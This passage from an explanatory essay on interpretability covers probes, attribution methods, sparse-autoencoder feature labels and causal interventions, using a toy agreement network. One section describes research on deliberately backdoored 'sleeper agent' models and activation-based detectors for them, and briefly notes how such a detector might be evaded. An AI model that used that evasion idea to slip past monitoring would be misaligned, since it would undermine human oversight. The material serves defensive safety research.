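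Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, but the study of bracket strings described earlier also found decodable information that transformers did not use. Ravichander and colleagues' main experiment would be hard to repeat on a large language model, because almost any property of a text helps to predict some later word.

### Probes as stand-ins for later layers

Engineers can write down every calculation that the later layers of a network perform, but this doesn't tell them how those layers handle information about, say, parts of speech. Harding sees probes as a way around this difficulty. A probe stands in for one way the later layers could decode the information.

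Not every successful probe is a plausible stand-in for the network's later layers. Harding tentatively suggests that a plausible one should be linear, and that no smaller probe of the same type should perform equally well. Both suggestions are open to revision, and the modular-arithmetic network shows why the linearity requirement has to be. This view also explains why control tasks make sense. A probe that looks up a memorised tag for each word is a poor stand-in for the later layers if they couldn't be doing the same.

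Harding distinguishes this from a second role, in which probes help researchers decide where to look. A deliberately weak probe may succeed only in a few middle layers, which makes those layers good candidates for closer study. The probe is useful for this even if later layers decode the property in a way unlike any linear probe.

In the toy network, a probe that reads *C* from *h*2 meets both of Harding's conditions because it is linear and as small as a probe can be, but the downstream system doesn't decode *C*. A probe that is a plausible stand-in for later layers therefore shows only how they could read a property. Researchers have to remove or change the information to find out whether those layers do read it.

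### Probes on current models

Researchers still use the early controls, in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies internal states that two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, produce while writing out their reasoning. Copying such a state into another run sometimes recovers the right answer, and the probes predict which states will succeed. Since states from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the "success" and "failure" labels among states from the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels.

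The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The real probes scored higher than the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. All 50 main probes scored higher than the controls, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

The worry about powerful probes also applies to recent tools that use a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. Barez and colleagues explain that such a tool may reconstruct the text the other model was processing and then infer a plausible description from that text. They cite recent studies that found this failure to be severe and common. The data-processing argument gives us reason to expect it, because when activations preserve the input, a capable enough model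 can recover the input and work from that.

Probes can also fail when the text or the model changes. Researchers usually draw the test sentences from the same source as the training sentences, so good results may not carry over to other text. In the toy network, a probe that predicts *N* from *h*2 is right in 90% of ordinary sentences, but it would be wrong every time on a collection in which the two nouns always differ in number. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one stage of a model's training gets worse when applied to another stage, because the directions that carry a property may have changed.

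### When is covariation enough?

Some uses of probes require only that an internal state be correlated with a property. If a company wants to know whether a model's activations reveal a user's medical condition, the risk of a leak is the same whether or not the model uses that information. It is harder to say whether correlation is enough for detecting bad behaviour.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024 instead of 2023. To build a detector, MacDiarmid and colleagues used pairs of short prompts, for instance a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one prompt and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for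 the other to get a single direction, then scored new inputs by how far the model's activations lay along it. The prompts used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the score separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%.

Barez and colleagues think that a detector like this does not need a causal explanation, because its purpose is to flag danger. This seems right for the inputs in the test. Whether the detector would work as well in a product depends partly on how rare the danger is. Suppose one input in 10,000 is triggered, and a detector catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine. Such a detector could still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine, but not for blocking users automatically.

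The covariation also has to last, and this may depend on whether the model uses the state. A detector that reads the subject's number from *h*2 fails when the nouns stop agreeing, but one that reads it from *h*1 still works. If the network's choice of verb depends on *h*1, the choice can't change while *h*1 stays the same. If the model doesn't use the state, someone trying to evade the detector might find inputs that change the state without changing the behaviour. Even when the model does use the state, the detector is only partly protected, because a large model may be able to produce the same behaviour in another way.

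A probe's failure to detect danger is also weaker evidence than a detection. Barez and colleagues consider early detection an appropriate use of probes, but advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe, or concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. The model may encode the danger in a form that the probe can't detect.

Finally, a detector can work without detecting what it is named for. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that theirs succeeded because triggered and ordinary inputs produced two widely separated groups of activations, which many directions could distinguish. If so, a high score is good evidence that the trigger is present but poor evidence that the direction represents danger, even though the researchers found that direction using questions about danger.

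## What do attribution scores and feature labels show?

A probe can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Attribution scores, which measure contributions to the output, can't always show this either. Methods define "contribution" differently, and under one common definition an input can get a high score even if the network doesn't use it.

Feature labeling is a separate practice from attribution. The features being labeled are learned directions in a network's activations, not the model's inputs, which papers on attribution often call "features". Unlike an attribution score, which is only a number, a label such as "references to coffee" names a property, so readers easily take it as a statement of what the direction represents.

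### Three ways to score an input

The simplest method multiplies each input by its gradient. In the toy network, "The keys to the cabinets" has *N* = *C* = +1 and *y* = 2. Grammatical number has only two values here, but the rule *y* = 2 × *N* also works for values in between. A small increase in *N* raises *y* by twice as much, so the gradient for *N* is 2. Changing *C* has no effect on *y*, so its gradient is 0. Both inputs are +1, so *N* gets a score of 2 and *C* gets a score of 0.

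A gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose the network capped *y* at 1. Lowering *N* slightly from +1 would then make no difference, and gradient times input would give the subject a score of 0, even though the subject alone determines the verb. Integrated gradients deals with this by following the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

score of input *j* = (*x*ⱼ − *x′*ⱼ) × average gradient for *j* along the line

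With the cap and a baseline of 0, the gradient for *N* is 2 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average is 1, so the subject gets a score of 1, which is the whole output.

Researchers have to choose the baseline, and their choice affects the scores. In the network without the cap, a baseline of *N* = *C* = 0 gives the subject a score of 2. A baseline of *N* = *C* = −1 gives it 4, because *y* then rises from −2 to 2 along the line.

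Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. Imagine someone who learns the inputs one at a time and updates their expectation of *y* after each. Let *v* be the expected output given the inputs they know so far. There are two possible orders, and each input's Shapley value is its average effect across them:

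score of *N* = ½[*v*(*N*) − *v*(nothing)] + ½[*v*(*N*, *C*) − *v*(*C*)]

score of *C* = ½[*v*(*C*) − *v*(nothing)] + ½[*v*(*N*, *C*) − *v*(*N*)]

Half of all subjects are plural, so *v*(nothing) = 0. If the subject is plural, *y* = 2, so *v*(*N*) and *v*(*N*, *C*) are both 2. Researchers disagree about the fourth term, *v*(*C*), the expected output given only that the nearest noun is plural.

### Credit for an input that the network ignores

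Conditional Shapley values respect the correlation between the inputs. Among sentences whose nearest noun is plural, 90% also have a plural subject, so

*v*(*C*) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6

Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values instead set the nearest noun to plural and let the subject vary as it does across all sentences. Half of the subjects are then singular, so *v*(*C*) = 0.

| Shapley values | *v*(*C*) | Score of *N* | Score of *C* |
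|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Interventional | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both pairs of scores add up to the output, but only the interventional pair describes what the network uses. The conditional score of 0.8 for *C* measures covariation and happens to equal the correlation between the two nouns. If the nouns agreed in 99% of sentences instead of 90%, the conditional scores would be 1.02 and 0.98, even though the network would be the same.

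For "The keys to the cabinet", the conditional scores are 2.8 for the subject and −0.8 for the nearest noun. The nearest noun has no influence on the toy network, because setting *C* to any value doesn't change the output. *Null importance* (2026) calls this the causal null property. But someone who studies agreement could easily take the −0.8 to mean that "cabinet" pulled the network towards a singular verb, which is the kind of influence that Linzen and colleagues found in a real network.

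Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional definition captures what it means to drop an input from a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts their view with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values for managing risk. The interventional method mixes values from different cases, so it may test a model on combinations that never occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows this with two correlated inputs, where many of the test points fall far outside the data the model would have been trained on. The same problem arises with language models, because replacing words independently produces strings that nobody would write.

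*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction about them need interventional values, because these were better guides to changing the prediction. In an experiment with gene-activity data, where the aim was scientific discovery, conditional values found more of the truly relevant inputs for one type of model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses another reason to credit an input that the model doesn't use. Doing so may reveal that the model relies on a proxy for that input, as when lenders used neighbourhood in place of race.

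A claim that a network uses some information therefore needs the interventional definition. Readers cannot always tell which definition a published score follows. The original paper on SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, used a conditional definition, but the usual implementation computes interventional values because they are easier to calculate.

### Why a score may not reveal use

Even interventional scores can be poor evidence about use when a model is more complicated than the toy network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that many people want, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if an input's score depends only on that input's own function whenever the model's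 output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties.

Together, these properties can prevent a score from showing how a small change in an input would affect the output. Suppose that a model rates loan applicants by income alone and gives one applicant 0.6, which is also its average rating. By completeness, the applicant's income gets a score of zero. A slightly higher income might raise the rating, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score is zero in all three cases because it compares the applicant's rating with the average, so it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what earning slightly more would do.

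Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any behaviour near a given example and any score, some model in the class has both. This is possible because the model's behaviour away from the example can be whatever produces that score. A test that relies on the score alone therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether a model is sensitive to an input.

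The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. To check, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

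So a score near zero is not good evidence that a network ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a clinical-trials study in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The toy network is an exception because the theorem doesn't apply to linear models. The proof also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

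Attribution scores are also limited when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose an output is *N* × *C* and both inputs are +1. Setting either input or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. If each input gets a score of 1, the scores correctly predict the effect of removing either input alone, but they add up to 2 for removing both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs can avoid the problem.

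As a reliable alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input many times and observing the model's output. In their example, with ten pixels and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 trials would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms.

### From inputs to internal parts

A perfectly accurate score on an input would still name no vehicle. Consider a second network with

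*h*1 = *N* + *C*, *h*2 = *N* − *C* and *y* = *h*1 + *h*2

It always gives the same output as the original network, because the two *C* terms cancel. Any method that considers only inputs and outputs must give both networks the same scores. Inside, however, they differ, as gradient times activation shows when we apply it to the hidden units:

| Phrase | Network | *N* | *C* | *h*1 | *h*2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
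| The keys to the cabinets | Original | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The keys to the cabinets | Second | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The keys to the cabinet | Original | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The keys to the cabinet | Second | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the original network, the attribution always goes to *h*1. In the second network, it shifts between the two units, and only their sum tracks the subject's number, so the vehicle is a direction rather than a single unit.

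An input score also does not show which property of the input matters. If the word "keys" gets a high score in a language model, the model may be responding to its grammatical number, its meaning or its final "s".

Scores on internal parts get closer to a claim about representation because they identify a candidate vehicle and estimate its effect. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe an example from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, several learned features were active, with labels such as "Los Angeles Lakers", "California" and "Capitals". Anthropic's researchers estimated each feature's effect on the answer without switching it off. These estimates matched the effects of switching features off much better than the features' activity did,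 so how active a feature is is a poor guide to how much it matters. But Ronge and colleagues object that the example shows only that the features were active, not how they interacted.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, score the links as well. The researchers replace part of each layer with an approximation made of learned features. They hold the model's attention fixed for a single prompt, so the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication. The graph has an arrow for each effect, from the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the output. In the toy network, it would show a path from *N* through *h*1 to *y*, and an arrow from *C* to *h*2 that leads no further.

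Researchers can use these graphs to form hypotheses about which internal states the network uses and in what order, which they can't do with input scores alone. But each graph describes the substitute, not the original model, and covers only one prompt. Because attention is held fixed, the graph also leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. Researchers therefore test the proposed paths by intervening in the original model. However, Joshi and colleagues say that removing a circuit (a group of parts that researchers credit with a behaviour) may change the behaviour without showing that the circuit is its only possible location. Also, a reader can understand a path through a feature labelled "California" only if that label is right.

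### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Most of the learned features that researchers label come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two steps:

*a* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*a* + *b*ₔ

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *a*, and the decoder uses *a* to reconstruct *x*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many nonzero numbers in *a*. Each position in *a* is a learned feature, and the matching column of *W*ₔ is its direction in the original network. The aim is to separate concepts that share neurons. The autoencoders that Ronge and colleagues studied have 32,768 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and Anthropic's largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million.

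A sparse autoencoder for the toy network could have four features, with exactly one active for each kind of sentence. For example, the first would be *a*1 = max(0, *h*1 + *h*2)/2, with the direction (+1, +1).

| Feature | Active on | Direction | Effect on *y* of raising it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*1 | The keys to the cabinets | (+1, +1) | +2 |
| *a*2 | The keys to the cabinet | (+1, −1) | +2 |
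| *a*3 | The key to the cabinets | (−1, +1) | −2 |
| *a*4 | The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | −2 |

These features reconstruct every activation perfectly. Four others would too, standing for a plural subject, a singular subject, a plural nearest noun and a singular nearest noun. But two of those four would be active in every sentence, so a procedure that rewards sparsity selects the features in the table instead. None of the selected features stands for a plural subject in general, although that is the distinction the network uses. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that a sparse autoencoder finds one economical way to describe activations, which doesn't show that it is the only way.

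The table also shows why two different labels can fit the same feature. Someone who labelled *a*1 and *a*2 by the sentences that activate them would call the first "both nouns plural" and the second "plural subject, singular noun nearby", but would call both "use a plural verb" if they went by the features' effects.

### Labels from causes and labels from effects

Researchers usually label a feature by what causes it to activate. A language model writes the label from the passages that activate the feature most. To score the label, researchers prompt a language model to use it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. A good score shows that the feature's activity covaries with what the label describes. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score doesn't confirm any causal role, and they cite work in which features of random structure also scored well.

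In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead labelled features by their effects on the model's output. One of their methods multiplies a feature's direction by the table of weights that the model uses to score next tokens, to find the tokens whose scores the direction raises most. Another amplifies the feature while the model reads ordinary text, and then records which tokens' scores change most. A language model turns the resulting list of tokens into a description.

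One of their features shows what each kind of label can miss. It was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted words about war. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave labels two tests. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, a language model saw three sets of text, one written while the researchers amplified this feature and two written while they amplified others. The label passed if the language model matched it to the right set, which a guess would do a third of the time. These are the pass rates for features from one part of each layer in two models:

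| Model | Label written from | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most activating passages | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effects of amplifying | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 65.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-2 small | Most activating passages | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| GPT-2 small | Effects of amplifying | 6.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-2 small | Both | 51.1% | 40.3% |

Labels from effects were clearly worse at predicting what activates a feature. They did only slightly better on the output test, where each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points. For another set of GPT-2 features, labels from activating passages did slightly better on that test (44.1% against 43.4%). The paper reports a more consistent advantage for labels from effects in its main comparisons, where gaps between the two kinds of label reached 15–30%. The low scores in the last column matter more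 for claims about representation, because the usual kind of label was no better than a guess at identifying what these features do in GPT-2 small.

The researchers also compared labels by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the label from effects was a more general version of the other, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation. One of these features was active on mentions of notable places, organisations and events, but promoted words about identity and self-reflection.

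Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their collection of text activates it. They can't write the usual kind of label for it, but it can still have effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the effects of 1,850 such features to guess what might activate them. They succeeded with 62% of those in the model's running list of numbers for each token, but only 9.1% of those in the other part of the network they examined. A feature may therefore seem dead only because the collection lacks text that would activate it.

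### Does a feature that tracks a word also produce it?

Arad and colleagues gave 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models separate scores for their relation to the model's input and their effect on its output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score is how much more likely the model becomes to produce a token from the list when the researchers amplify the feature.

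Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third of the network showed the opposite pattern. A feature from layer 8 that was active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school". Amplifying a feature from layer 22 with a low input score and a high output score made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

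The network does use the "primary" feature. Arad and colleagues note that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary", since "school" often follows that word. This use fits the label "the last word was 'primary'" rather well. The output score is low because it is based only on the words on the feature's own list. So a low output score can mean that a state helps to describe the text so far, rather than directly producing the next word.

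The difference matters for steering, which means changing activations to push a model's output in some direction. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of on-topic words per text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. On a standard benchmark, the best results after filtering were 0.546 for one layer and 0.470 for another, two to three times the published scores for this kind of steering. Much of that gain came from their own set-up, which scored 0.293 and 0.387 without filtering. Simply asking the model to write about the topic scored above 1.

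Later work supports the main finding. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activity best correlates with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how close a feature's direction lies to those of other features, and could partly predict from this how much steering the feature needs. In one of their models, this closeness predicted only whether a feature had any effect. Even so, it provides information about a feature's role that no collection of activating passages contains.

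### The coffee feature that activates on coffins

In these studies, labels were wrong because a feature's causes and effects differed, but Ronge and colleagues found wrong labels even for features whose causes and effects matched.

Some features in Llama 3.1 8B behaved as their labels suggested. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

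A feature in layer 29 had a similar label, "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin", its normal continuation, and used alternatives such as "casket". The feature's activity and effects both fit "the letters 'coff'", so the original label was wrong. Similarly, a "Morocco" feature was active on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

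The mistaken label probably arose because most words that contain "coff" are about coffee, so a language model given only the most activating passages is unlikely to suggest coffins. Researchers can investigate this case of the disjunction problem by writing sentences that fit one description but not the other. A few sentences about funerals would have exposed the mistake without any intervention.

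Features with the same label can also behave differently. Llama's autoencoders contain three features labelled exactly "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, which differ in what activates them and in what they do. Another feature, whose label mentions climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to test the method, so the examples can't be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. But they show that a feature may not behave as its label suggests, even when the label is specific and plausible.

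### What a label means

The words "references to coffee" can express a different claim on each reading of "represents":

| Reading | What the label means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation | The feature is active when the text mentions coffee and rarely otherwise | Activity on "coffin" |
| Use | Later layers use the feature in a way that fits coffee | Suppressing it removes "coffin" |
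| Substantial | The feature has a content about coffee, which is false when the text doesn't mention coffee | A better case for some other content |

Labels based on the passages that activate a feature support at most the covariation reading, and only for text like that in the collection. Labels based on the feature's effects support part of the use reading, because they show what the feature does to the output but not whether it does so in response to coffee. A researcher who says that the network uses the feature to represent coffee needs both kinds of label.

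On the substantial reading, the feature could mean coffee and its response to "coffin" could be an error, so that response need not count against the label. The intervention makes this hard to believe, because the network also uses the feature to write "coffin" where that is the right word. If training rewarded the feature for helping to predict both words, its history gives no reason to treat the response to "coffin" as an error.

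## What does changing an internal state show?

Researchers learned what the "coff" feature does by suppressing it and reading what the model wrote instead. This evidence differs from a correlation because the researcher, not the input, sets the state's value. In ordinary sentences, the idle unit *h*2 usually matches the verb because both usually match the subject. When the researcher sets *h*2 by hand, its value no longer depends on the sentence, so any change in the verb must come from *h*2.

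### Removing, copying and pushing

An ablation deletes a state, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation patching runs the network on two inputs and copies a state from one run into the other. Steering adds a multiple of some direction to the activation. The toy network gives "The key to the cabinet" a score of −2, and these interventions change the score as follows:

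| Intervention | Score after changing *h*1 | Score after changing *h*2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: set the unit to 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Patching: copy the unit from "The keys to the cabinets" | +2 | −2 |
| Steering: add 2 to the unit | +2 | −2 |
| Steering: add 5 to the unit | +8 | −2 |

Ablating *h*1 leaves the network with no preference between the verbs, while patching or steering it reverses the choice. Changing *h*2 has no effect on the choice. The last row shows a risk of steering. Adding 5 makes *h*1 equal to 4, a value no sentence produces, and a larger network's response to such a value may reveal little about how it normally works.

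Joshi and colleagues place results like these on the middle rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The bottom rung concerns correlations, the middle rung the effects of deliberate changes, and the top rung what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose that changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new ways of tricking the model.

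### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching can also test a claim about the steps that a network goes through. The claim consists of a short algorithm and a mapping from the algorithm's variables to internal states. One such algorithm for the toy network has two steps:

1. Let *S* be the number of the subject.
2. Choose the verb form that matches *S*.

The natural mapping pairs *S* with *h*1. To test it, researchers pick a base sentence and a source sentence at random. They work out which verb the algorithm would output for the base sentence if *S* took its value from the source sentence. Then they copy *h*1 from the source run into the base run, which is called an interchange intervention, and check whether the network outputs the same verb. The share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal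 abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description whose variables respond to changes in the same way as the network's internal states.

| Variable that decides the verb | Unit paired with it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the subject | *h*1 | 100% |
| Number of the subject | *h*2 | 50% |
| Number of the nearest noun | *h*1 | 90% |
| Number of the nearest noun | *h*2 | 50% |

Chance would produce an accuracy of 50%. The 90% in the third row only reflects how often the two nouns agree, and it would fall to zero if the nouns differed in every source sentence.

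In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation's intermediate values, as well as its outputs, to match the network's layer by layer, because an explanation can produce the same outputs by different steps. For example, the second network in the discussion of attribution has the same outputs as the original, but patching *h*1 alone does not reliably transfer the subject's number, because only the sum of the network's two units carries it. In large networks, researchers often search for the direction that carries a variable by training a direction to make interchange interventions succeed.

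### Harding's criterion for use

Even a clear effect doesn't show which property the network was using, since one activation can carry information about many properties. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that removes the information about one property, *Z*, from the activation *h*, so that the changed activation *a*(*h*) keeps all the other information in *h*.

The ablate condition concerns every probe *g* that predicts *Z* successfully and is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers might decode it. The intervention must make all of these probes less certain:

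*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*))

Harding requires this of all such probes because nobody knows which of them, if any, resembles what the later layers do.

The control condition concerns every other property *Y*. The predictions of successful, plausible probes for *Y* must stay about the same:

*D*(*g*ᵧ(*h*) ‖ *g*ᵧ(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

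The network uses the information about *Z* on a given input if and only if an intervention that meets both conditions makes the output worse "in an expected way". Harding illustrates "an expected way" with an example from a referee. A model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing grammatical number leaves each with 50%, the model was using number. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. Reversing the tense flag *f* would have an effect like this.

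Researchers can also test the intervention on inputs where the property is irrelevant. English uses the same verb in "The key fell" and "The keys fell", so removing information about grammatical number should not affect the choice of "fell". If it does, the intervention has probably damaged something else.

Harding presents all this as an ideal that experiments can only approach, because nobody can train every probe or control for every property. In practice, researchers can train several probes for each property, control for the properties that feature in rival explanations, make the smallest change that works, and compare its effects with those of random changes of the same size. Patching seems to avoid the difficulty if the two inputs differ only in *Z*, but such pairs are hard to construct outside simple grammar, and the researcher still has to assume that the network processed the source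 input correctly.

### Damage without use

The control condition can look like a technicality, but without it the toy network appears to use the nearest noun. Imagine a researcher who wants to remove all linear information about *C* from the activation. Since the two nouns usually agree, *C* predicts part of *h*1 as well as all of *h*2. The best linear prediction of *h*1 is 0.8 × *C*, where 0.8 is the correlation between the nouns. Subtracting the predictions changes the units to

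*h*1 − 0.8 × *C* and 0

These are the results for plural subjects, with the score *y* converted to a probability by the usual formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*y*)):

| Phrase | *h*1 before | *h*1 after | *y* before | *y* after | Probability of a plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | Falls from 88% to 60% |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.6 | Rises from 88% to 97% |

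Singular subjects give the same results with the signs reversed. In the 90% of sentences whose nouns agree, the score shrinks from 2 to 0.4, and the network's confidence in the right verb drops sharply. The subtraction caused this drop by damaging the information about the subject, but someone who saw only the drop might conclude that the network had been using the nearest noun.

Harding's control condition reveals the mistake. If a probe reads *N* from *h*1 with a weight of 2, the probability it assigns would also drop from 88% to 60% on these sentences, which is a divergence of about 0.28 bits instead of zero. Setting *h*2 to zero affects neither that probe nor the output. However, *h*1 still predicts *C* in 90% of sentences, so setting *h*2 to zero doesn't meet the ablate condition if a probe with that accuracy counts as successful.

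Testing on inputs where the properties are no longer correlated, an option Harding mentions, can solve this problem. In a collection of sentences whose nouns agree only half of the time, *C* predicts nothing about *h*1. The same procedure then removes *h*2, leaves *h*1 intact and has no effect on the verb.

The subtraction also leaves enough information for a nonlinear probe to recover both nouns exactly, because *h*1 is then ±0.2 when the nouns agree and ±1.8 when they differ.

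### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an early large test of this kind on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. The input included each word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before the removal was about 94%.

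The experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of directions as the original intervention, but chosen at random. The other gave the correct labels back to the network, retrained the layers after the intervention, and checked whether performance recovered.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
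|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries quite well, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that a probe can decode and the next step does not need. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing this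 information did lower accuracy, by about one point.

The largest effects are the least informative, because removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves only 30, whatever the removed directions represent. Restoring the labels for grammatical relations brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With the original method, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE removes all linear information about the property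 while changing the activations as little as possible. Each cell gives word-prediction accuracy after targeted removal, then after random removal:

| Property removed | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

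The results therefore still supported the conclusion that these properties matter, but the effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 or 15 points instead of 85. The effect also varied by type of word. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, using twelve classes, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points with either method, while accuracy on verbs did not change.

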